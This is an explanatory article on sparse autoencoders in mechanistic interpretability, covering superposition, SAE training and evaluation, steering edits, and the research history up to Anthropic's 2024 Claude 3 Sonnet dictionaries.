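# Sparse autoencoders as a tool for interpreting large language models: methods, adoption and disputes

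## What a sparse autoencoder is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers then look at the texts on which each direction is active and try to name it, with labels such as "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does from its internal workings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each trained SAEs on their own models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of the method. Researchers still disagree about how much the directions reveal about the language model's own computation.

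### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this sum and adds the result to it. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The hidden units of the MLP are its neurons.

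*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia-70M, a small open model whose residual stream holds 512 numbers per token. These numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. Most SAE work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes each property of the text as a direction in this space, and that the activation reaches further along that direction the more strongly the property is present. Word embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents single words, are the standard example. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen".

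A feature is a property that the model represents. The term is hard to define more precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing firmly to any of them.

Features need not line up with the individual numbers in the list. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible linear transformation to a word embedding, then undoing it in the weights that follow, would leave the model's behavior unchanged but change what every coordinate means. So it makes little sense to ask what coordinate 37 of an embedding stands for. Features are more likely to line up with neurons, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special.

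### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example, from an image model, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. An observer who sees that such a neuron is active learns little about what the model has detected in the input.

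One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The theoretical paper *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing features in activations from accessing them with a linear readout, and concludes that an exponential number can be both represented and accessed if few are active at once.

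Whether training would ever produce such an arrangement is a different matter, and this is what Elhage and colleagues tested. They made artificial data with known features. Each of $n$ features is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A tiny network compresses the $n$ values into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover them:

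$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the network's direction for feature $i$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

Without the ReLU, the network always kept the $m$ most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the result depended on how sparse the features were. When a network with two dimensions was given five features that were usually all active, it kept the two most important ones and represented them at right angles. When the features were sparse, it represented more than two. For example, it arranged five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, as the corners of a regular pentagon.

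Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between benefit and interference. Storing an extra feature lowers the error on that feature. But once the directions overlap, an active feature also causes interference, which means false readings on its neighbours. In a purely linear network, this interference always adds at least as much error as storing the extra feature removes. The ReLU changes this balance by removing negative false readings, and a slightly negative bias $b$ removes small positive ones as well. Sparsity reduces interference further, since features that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

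The switch between regimes is abrupt. With two features and a single dimension, the network can drop one feature or store the two as opposites, $+1$ and $-1$, but then it cannot represent both at once. Both the trained networks and a closed-form calculation jump from one solution to the other as sparsity and importance vary. Another experiment trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features. Sparse enough data also led to superposition in this network, so overlapping directions can support some computation as well as storage.

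It is less clear how much of this holds for language models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the tidy geometry. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) claims that large language models exhibit strong superposition, in quantitative agreement with a toy model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

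Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one explanation for them. Bricken and colleagues give a small example of polysemanticity without superposition. In it, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron is polysemantic, on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

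This example influenced how researchers dealt with superposition. Elhage and colleagues had suggested training language models without superposition, looking for the overlapping directions in a model after training, or combining the two. Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models with very sparse activity, but the neurons stayed polysemantic, so they searched for the directions in a trained model instead.

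### Encoder, decoder and loss

The search is an old mathematical problem, known as sparse coding or dictionary learning. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a method that learns a set of small image patterns and can rebuild a natural photograph from only a few of them at a time. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs directly to that line of work. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) dates one common formulation of the SAE to 2011, when researchers trained such networks directly on images and found units that responded to edges.

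For language models the input is an activation $x$ with $D$ numbers. The SAE has a hidden layer of $F$ units, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$. Each hidden unit is a latent. The encoder computes a value for every latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ reads. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

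$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions plus a constant. Together, the directions form the dictionary. Most papers call the latents "features". This name tends to obscure the fact that a latent is part of the SAE, and that separate evidence is needed to show it matches anything the language model itself represents.

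Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many activations:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The remaining term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, which equals their plain sum because ReLU never gives a negative value. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that without the penalty, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating out any features. A higher penalty weight $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

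An SAE could avoid the penalty in this loss without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all its latent values and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues, prevent this by holding every direction at length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction, which has the same effect.

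Training changes only the SAE's weights and biases, while the language model stays frozen (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer model on 40 million stretches of text, kept the MLP activations of 250 tokens from each, shuffled them, and trained the SAE on about 8 billion of them. The training data has no labels, and the loss does not depend on what the language model does with the activation afterwards. So if a latent has a sensible effect on the model's output, the SAE was not trained to produce that effect.

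### A worked example in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found that three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions arrange themselves as an equilateral triangle. This is small enough to follow by hand. Take three directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5, 0.866), \quad f_3 = (-0.5, -0.866)$$

If the SAE uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, with no bias, the value of latent $i$ is the dot product of $f_i$ with $x$, or zero if the product is negative. Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder to the decoder in this way but kept a bias in the encoder. Any two of the three directions have a dot product of $-0.5$.

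Suppose the model has encoded a single feature at strength 2, so that $x = 2f_2 = (-1, 1.732)$. The three dot products are $-1$, $2$ and $-1$. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so only latent 2 is active, and the reconstruction $2f_2$ is exact. Although only one latent is active, both coordinates of $x$ are nonzero. Someone who looked at the first coordinate alone would find $-1$ for both $2f_2$ and $2f_3$, and might well conclude that the coordinate responds to two unrelated things.

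Now let two features occur together at strength 1, so $x = f_1 + f_2 = (0.5, 0.866)$. The dot product with $f_1$ is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, because $f_2$ contributes $-0.5$. Latent 2 also gets $0.5$, and latent 3 gets $-1$, which ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is $0.5f_1 + 0.5f_2 = (0.25, 0.433)$, half of $x$. ReLU cannot remove the interference this time, because the interference has lowered the values of latents that should be active.

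With $\lambda = 0.1$, the squared error is $0.25^2 + 0.433^2 = 0.25$, the penalty is $0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.10$, and the loss is 0.35. Other latent values would have done better with the same dictionary:

| Values of latents 1 and 2 | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (from the encoder) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 1 (the true strengths) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 (the lowest loss) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

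The gap between 0.35 and 0.19 arises because the encoder must find good values with only one multiplication and one ReLU. Finding the best sparse combination exactly is, in general, computationally intractable. Bricken and colleagues accepted the weaker method partly because it can handle billions of activations, and partly because they worried that a stronger one might recover features that the language model cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

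The last row of the table shows shrinkage, a side effect of the L1 penalty. Even the latent values that minimize the loss are 0.9 where the true value is 1, because making a latent slightly too small lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. Later variants reduce shrinkage, for instance by keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents and dropping the penalty.

The encoder can also differ from the decoder. Suppose the three decoder directions stay the same, but latent 1 reads along $(1, 0.577)$ and latent 2 along $(0, 1.155)$. For $x = f_1 + f_2$, both latents now equal 1 and the reconstruction is exact. Single features are still reconstructed correctly. But the squared error on $f_1 + f_3$ and on $f_2 + f_3$ rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so the change helps only if features 1 and 2 occur together more often than the other pairs. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar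 effect in their trained SAEs: where several latents wrote similar directions, the directions they read were further apart, which reduced the crosstalk. They left the encoder and decoder untied for that reason. Cunningham and colleagues preferred tied weights, which halve the memory and make it clear which direction belongs to a latent.

### How well an SAE fits

A few numbers recur in nearly every paper. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

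$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and the sums run over many tokens. For the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, L0 was below 300 and variance explained was at least 65%. The dictionaries ranged from about 1 million to about 34 million latents, so a single token used a minute fraction of them.

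The triangle shows that variance explained can be high even when the SAE reconstructs many activations poorly. Suppose there are six activations, one for each direction alone at strength 2 and one for each pair of directions at strength 1. The tied SAE uses one latent for each single direction and two for each pair, so L0 is 1.5. The average activation is zero, the total variation is 15 and the total squared error is 0.75, which gives a variance explained of 95%. Yet the SAE reconstructs the three pairs at half their correct length. Those activations are short, so their errors add little to the total squared error.

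A more demanding check is to replace the language model's activation at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. This rise in the model's loss is the splice loss. Researchers often compare it with the rise from setting the whole activation to zero. In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, splicing raised the loss 21% as much as zeroing the MLP's activations did, so they described the SAE as recovering 79% of the loss. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. They advise taking such percentages "with a significant grain of salt", because they expect a long tail of rare features, where each further gain requires more and more latents.

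A dead latent is one that never activates, or at least not over a large sample. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. By that count, about 2% of the latents in their 1-million-latent SAE were dead, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. Dead latents do not harm the reconstruction, but they take up memory and computation, and they make a dictionary's size a poor guide to how much it contains. Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents during training by resetting them to point at activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

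None of these numbers measures whether a latent means anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but found none that satisfied them, so they used a mix of measurements and manual inspection of latents.

### Probes, steering and edits

Linear probes are often used alongside SAEs. A linear probe is a simple classifier on activations. The researcher chooses a concept, collects examples with and without it, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the concept is present. Barez and colleagues describe how, mostly between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to test whether a layer's activations held information on syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. A probe needs labels and detects only the concept it was trained on, whereas an SAE needs no labels and returns thousands or millions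 of unnamed candidate directions. A weakness of both methods is that they can find information in an activation that the model does not use.

Steering bears on that weakness. It means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction may come from an SAE's decoder, from a probe, or from the difference between average activations on two sets of texts. If adding a supposed "Arabic script" direction makes the model write in Arabic script, that is evidence that the direction affects the model's behavior.

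With an SAE, one steers by editing latent values, and there are two ways to pass the edit on to the model. Let $z$ be the original latent values and $z'$ the edited ones. The simpler way is to decode the edited values and put the result in place of the activation:

$$x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z' + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

This discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The model then receives the edit together with the reconstruction error, and any change in its behaviour could be due to either. The error-preserving edit adds only the change:

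$$x' = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z)$$

In the triangle, take $x = f_1 + f_2$ again and switch off latent 2, from 0.5 to 0. Full replacement gives $0.5f_1$, so feature 1 loses half its strength even though the edit was meant to change only feature 2. The error-preserving edit gives $f_1 + 0.5f_2$. This leaves feature 1 intact but removes only half of feature 2, because an error-preserving edit can remove only as much of a feature as the latent captured. Its advantage is clearest when no latent is changed ($z' = z$), since it then returns $x$ exactly, while full replacement halves it.

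Cunningham and colleagues used the error-preserving form in 2023 to carry latent values from a run on one sentence into a run on another. Bricken and colleagues also preserved the error when they switched off a latent, subtracting only that latent's contribution. Ordinary steering with a decoder direction is the same operation, with $\alpha$ as the change in one latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who compare the two edits, add that keeping the error does not ensure that the edited activation resembles anything the model would produce by itself. They recommend comparing an edit's effect with the effects of an empty edit and of other edits of the same size.

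## 2022–2023: First results on small language models

### Synthetic data with known directions

In the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), of the AI safety company Conjecture, started with artificial activations whose features they had chosen, because there is no list of a real language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against. Zeyu Yun and colleagues had already tried dictionary learning on a transformer in 2021, but they looked for fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions, while superposition requires looking for more.

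Sharkey and colleagues drew 512 random directions, or features, in a 256-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about five features, with random strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others. They had also meant some features to occur together, but a reader pointed out that their procedure correlated only the features' frequencies.

They trained SAEs on this data and measured how much of the original set each one had found, using the mean max cosine similarity:

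$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(d_j, f_g)$$

For each true direction $f_g$, this measure takes the cosine of the angle between it and the closest decoder direction $d_j$, then averages over all $G$ true directions. A value of 1 means that every true direction has an exact match. Extra latents do not lower the value, because only the closest latent to each true direction counts.

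With a suitable penalty weight, the SAE recovered almost all of the directions, which mildly surprised the researchers because training had rewarded only reconstruction and sparsity. Suitable weights ranged from about 0.03 to 0.3, and dictionaries with up to eight times the true number of features also worked. When the penalty was too low, the SAE reconstructed the activations well but found the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary is right. In June 2023, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* replicated the result with public code (the original code was proprietary) and noted that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated it.

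The results on a real language model were much less clear. Sharkey and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia and trained SAEs on its MLP activations. Because they didn't know the true feature directions, they compared dictionaries of different sizes with one another. They reasoned that two dictionaries that agreed had probably both found the features, since a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. This method worked on the artificial data, but on the language model the similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. They listed several possible reasons, including too little training, noise in the activations, and the possibility that real features have no single consistent direction.

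They also estimated, very tentatively, that the model, whose residual stream had 256 dimensions, stored more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later wrote that he regretted giving a number because many readers had given it too much weight, and that the SAEs were probably undertrained. In April 2023 the group published a short update on a far smaller language model, with a 16-dimensional residual stream. The results looked much more like those on artificial data.

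### Automated interpretation

Comparing dictionaries says nothing about what the latents respond to, and reading thousands of them by hand takes a long time. In May 2023, researchers at OpenAI published a way to have a language model do the reading. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. It works the same way for neurons and latents:

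1. Run the model on many passages, record how active the neuron is on each token, and rescale the values to small whole numbers.
2. Show GPT-4 some passages on which the neuron is most active, together with the values, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, without the true values, and ask it to predict the neuron's activity on each token.
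4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true values. This is the description's score.

An incomplete description of a neuron can still score well. Suppose a neuron has the values 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6 on five tokens, where the 8 falls on a legal citation and the 6 on a Korean word. From the description "legal citations", the language model might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score, which is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, is 0.75, although the description leaves out half of what the neuron responds to. If the test passages contain no Korean, the score is 1.

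Descriptions drawn from the strongest activations are especially prone to this error. One kind of text can fill all the top passages, so GPT-4 gets no examples of the others. Bricken and colleagues point out that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single thing when one reads only their top examples. Adding random passages to the test helps less than one might expect, because a sparse latent is inactive on most random text. The test then mainly measures whether the language model can tell strong activity from none.

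OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 (about one in 300) scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". It cautioned that short descriptions may not suit neurons that respond to many things or to something people have no word for. The method worked less well on larger models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*.

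Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and got worse results. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others. They also tested whether the neuron affects the model's behaviour as the description implies. For a supposed "years" neuron, they would prompt the model to name the year after a given one, replace the neuron's value with the value it takes when the prompt contains a different year, and check whether the answer changed to match. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no effect of the kind described. The descriptions may have been poor, or the neurons may have responded to unrelated things, which no short description can fit. If the neurons were the problem, SAE latents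 should do better on the same test.

### Latents compared with other directions

Cunningham and colleagues tested this in September 2023. They were a small group from EleutherAI (a nonprofit that publishes open language models), the research training programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, where Sharkey had moved. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream of two of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have 70 million and 410 million parameters. A training run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

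For the scoring, they recorded each latent's activity on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. GPT-4 wrote a description from five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activity. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activity on five other strong fragments and five random ones. They used GPT-3.5 for this step because the scoring needed token probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The highest-scoring latent was described as responding to "the number '5'" and, more weakly, to names and some nouns. The lowest-scoring one was described as responding to "actions performed by a subject or object".

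They compared 150 latents with 150 directions from each of several other methods:

- the individual coordinates of the residual stream;
- random directions;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most;
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of one another.

In the early layers, latents scored far higher than any of the alternatives. By layer 4 they were level with ICA, and in the last layer they were barely ahead of the alternatives. The paper suggests that later latents may be best described by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. When the descriptions were scored on random fragments only, all the scores fell, but the latents stayed ahead, most clearly in the early layers. The coordinates of the residual stream are a weak baseline because there is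 little reason to expect them to mean anything individually. ICA is a stronger baseline, and how the latents compared with it depended on the layer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether latents affect the model's output using a task called indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store, and Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on such sentences and on versions that replaced "Bob" with another name, such as "Vanessa". At layer 11, they copied the values of a few latents from the Vanessa run into the Bob run, leaving the reconstruction error in place. They then measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A search algorithm ranked the latents from most to least useful.

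Copying latents took fewer edits than copying principal components to bring the predictions equally close to the target, and it changed the activations less in total. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity. However, sparser dictionaries capture less of the activation, so they could not ultimately bring the predictions as close to the target. The test covered one simple task with 50 examples and did not include single neurons or probes.

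They also examined individual latents by hand. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token. The latent was inactive on some apostrophes, such as those in "I'll" and "don't", where other latents were active.

Cunningham and colleagues, who presented the paper at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024, also reported limitations of their SAEs. When they replaced the layer-2 activations of Pythia-70M with the reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by $\ln(40/25) \approx 0.47$. Their training procedure could not reliably learn dictionaries larger than the number of neurons in the MLP layers. When they varied the penalty weight, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, and no level of sparsity stood out. They took this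 as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

A few weeks later, in October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They credit Sharkey and colleagues with concentrating on the SAE while it was still one of several approaches at Anthropic. They studied a much smaller model than Cunningham and colleagues had, but in more depth. It was a one-layer transformer with an attention block, an MLP with 512 neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is close to linear, so researchers can read it almost directly from the weights.

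They trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, hoping that so much data for such a small model would produce cleaner features. They also trained a second copy from a different random starting point. On each copy they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, using the about 8 billion MLP activations described earlier. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron. A single latent in a smaller dictionary often corresponded to several narrower latents in a larger one, a pattern they named feature splitting.

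### One latent through its checks

Bricken and colleagues examined four latents in detail and acknowledge picking ones that would be easy to check. These respond to Arabic script (latent A/1/3450), Hebrew script, DNA sequences, and base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

They began with what activates it. Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of all scripts, so a program can recognise them without a language model. For each piece of text $s$, the authors estimated

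$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive when the text is more likely in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, a share more than 600 times as high. The percentage depends heavily on how active the latent is. It is 98% when the activity is above 5, and only 25% when the latent is barely active. Someone who read only the strongest examples would come away with too clean a picture. On the other hand, weak activity has little effect on the output, and Arabic text accounts for most of the latent's activity if one weights each token by its strength.

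The latent also misses some Arabic text. In the sample examined in the paper, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", and a different latent was active on those five. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens, and A/1/3450 is usually active only on the second, while a third latent is active on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activity and the Arabic score was 0.74. So "Arabic script" describes A/1/3450 quite well, but it is only one of the latents that represent Arabic script in the dictionary.

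"Towards Monosemanticity" used three methods to test how the latent labelled as Arabic script affects the model's output. The first multiplied the latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights to see which next tokens it makes more likely. Most tokens scored near zero, but a small separate group, made up of Arabic characters and parts of characters, scored well above it. The second switched the latent off while the model read real text. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens and improved only its predictions of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. The third held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the generated text fitted the label. These are probably the most convincing of the paper's checks, because the SAE had no access to the output weights during training.

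The SAE did not appear to have simply copied a neuron that was already easy to interpret. Only one neuron had any Arabic text among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction was spread over many neurons, 27 of which had a weight of at least 0.1.

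Finally, Bricken and colleagues checked whether the same latent appeared in the second copy of the model. A dictionary for that copy contained a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of A/1/3450. The two latents' effects on the output correlated much less, at 0.23. Because both latents clearly make Arabic tokens more likely, Bricken and colleagues attribute the low figure to the thousands of other tokens on which both have small and more or less random effects.

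### Ratings of typical latents

Four well-chosen latents provide little evidence about the other 4,092. Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 latents that were never active on 100 million examples and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, then rated a sample of the remaining latents together with neurons, without knowing which were which.

The researchers divided each latent's and neuron's range of activity into 11 equal intervals, so that the rater would see examples from the whole range and not just the top ones. The rater, one of the paper's authors, scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. He gave up to 14 points based on his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the active tokens and the effects on the output. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that he could not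 form a guess. This large gap rests on his ratings alone. Intervals with strong activity fitted the interpretations better than those with weak activity. The paper acknowledges that this may mean the latents are "not quite right", for instance because a latent points in a slightly different direction from the feature it should match.

To cover more latents, the researchers automated interpretation with Anthropic's own model, Claude 2. Claude received 49 examples of each latent, including weak and random ones, and wrote a description. In a new conversation, it used the description to predict the latent's activity on 60 short examples in a single reply, which took less computation than a separate prompt for each example. The researchers estimated that predicting the activity of 100,000 latents on one passage of 4,096 tokens by the straightforward method would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.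 In a simpler test, Claude used the description to predict whether a given token was likely to come next when the latent was active. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude also predicted the activity of latents significantly better than that of neurons.

In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the numbers inside each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys whatever the model has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. On predicted activity, the latents from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the trained model. Many of them were active on only one particular token, which is very easy to describe and predict. Among latents that responded to more than one token, those from the trained model scored higher. The human ratings and the next-token test also favoured the trained model. A high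 activity score can therefore come from patterns in the text alone, so evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned has to come mostly from its effects on the output.

### Limits and replication

The reconstruction missed some of what the MLP contributed, and Bricken and colleagues did not believe the latents they found were completely monosemantic. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", although they saw the agreement between their two models as a point in favour of real features. They matched each latent to the closest one in the other model's dictionary, and the median correlation in activity was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. However, both models had the same design and training data, so some agreement is to be expected. Bricken and colleagues also warned that the one-layer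 model's nearly linear output, which made it convenient to study, might make the results less likely to carry over to deeper models, though the work on Pythia reassured them.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on an open one-layer model. In a comment published with the paper, he reported that the core results seemed to hold and that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. About 92% of the decoder directions were spread over more than ten neurons. But more than half of his latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. The direction reappeared when he retrained from other random starting points, and he could not work out what it meant. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar group of very rare latents, which they considered an artefact of SAE training.

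The largest model in any of these SAE experiments was Pythia-410M, and it was unclear whether anyone could afford to train SAEs on much larger models. Bricken and colleagues considered a single MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times that size. The encoder and the decoder would each need $10{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000$ weights, about 20 billion in total. Because many features are rare, the SAE might also need to be trained on a substantial part of the language model's own training data. They thought it plausible that training an SAE could cost more than training the model it was meant to explain. They were still optimistic because progress now depended largely on engineering and scale, in which the large AI companies had plenty of experience.

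## 2024: Three companies apply the method to large models

### Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

On May 21, 2024, Anthropic published results from SAEs that Templeton and colleagues had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that customers were already using. Sonnet was the medium-sized model of its generation, and Anthropic did not disclose how many parameters it had.

The activations all came from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than the hidden layer of an MLP, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. The researchers expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. They also suspected that large models often build up a single feature over several layers. Because the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs, an SAE trained on it can capture such a feature whole, unless later layers also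 add to it.

The SAEs had the same basic design as those of 2023, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. The main change was in how the researchers chose the training settings. The cost of training grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so for a fixed budget a larger dictionary gets less training. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations and looked for the lowest loss at each budget. This lowest loss fell roughly as a power law of the compute $C$:

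$$L_{\min}(C) \approx a\,C^{-b}$$

Each doubling of compute therefore lowered the loss by about the same percentage, a pattern known as a scaling law. The best numbers of latents and training steps also grew as power laws with compute, the number of latents somewhat faster. The researchers extrapolated these trends to decide how long to train the dictionary of 34 million latents.

A scaling law of this kind is used to find settings that lower the training loss, which is a stand-in for interpretability. Dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but Templeton and colleagues had "little confidence" that this loss was the best target. When they tried a different penalty, based on the tanh function, their usual measurements improved but the latents became less interpretable, and they did not know why.

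Because 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, only about 12 million were in use, and these did not cover all of the model's knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They also searched for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name occurred in text. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

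A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction, because broader latents can jointly specify it. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that the model had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They expected that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Claude had. The worry about cost from 2023 was therefore partly justified, since Anthropic could afford a large dictionary for one layer of a commercial model but not a complete one.

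### From Arabic script to abstract concepts

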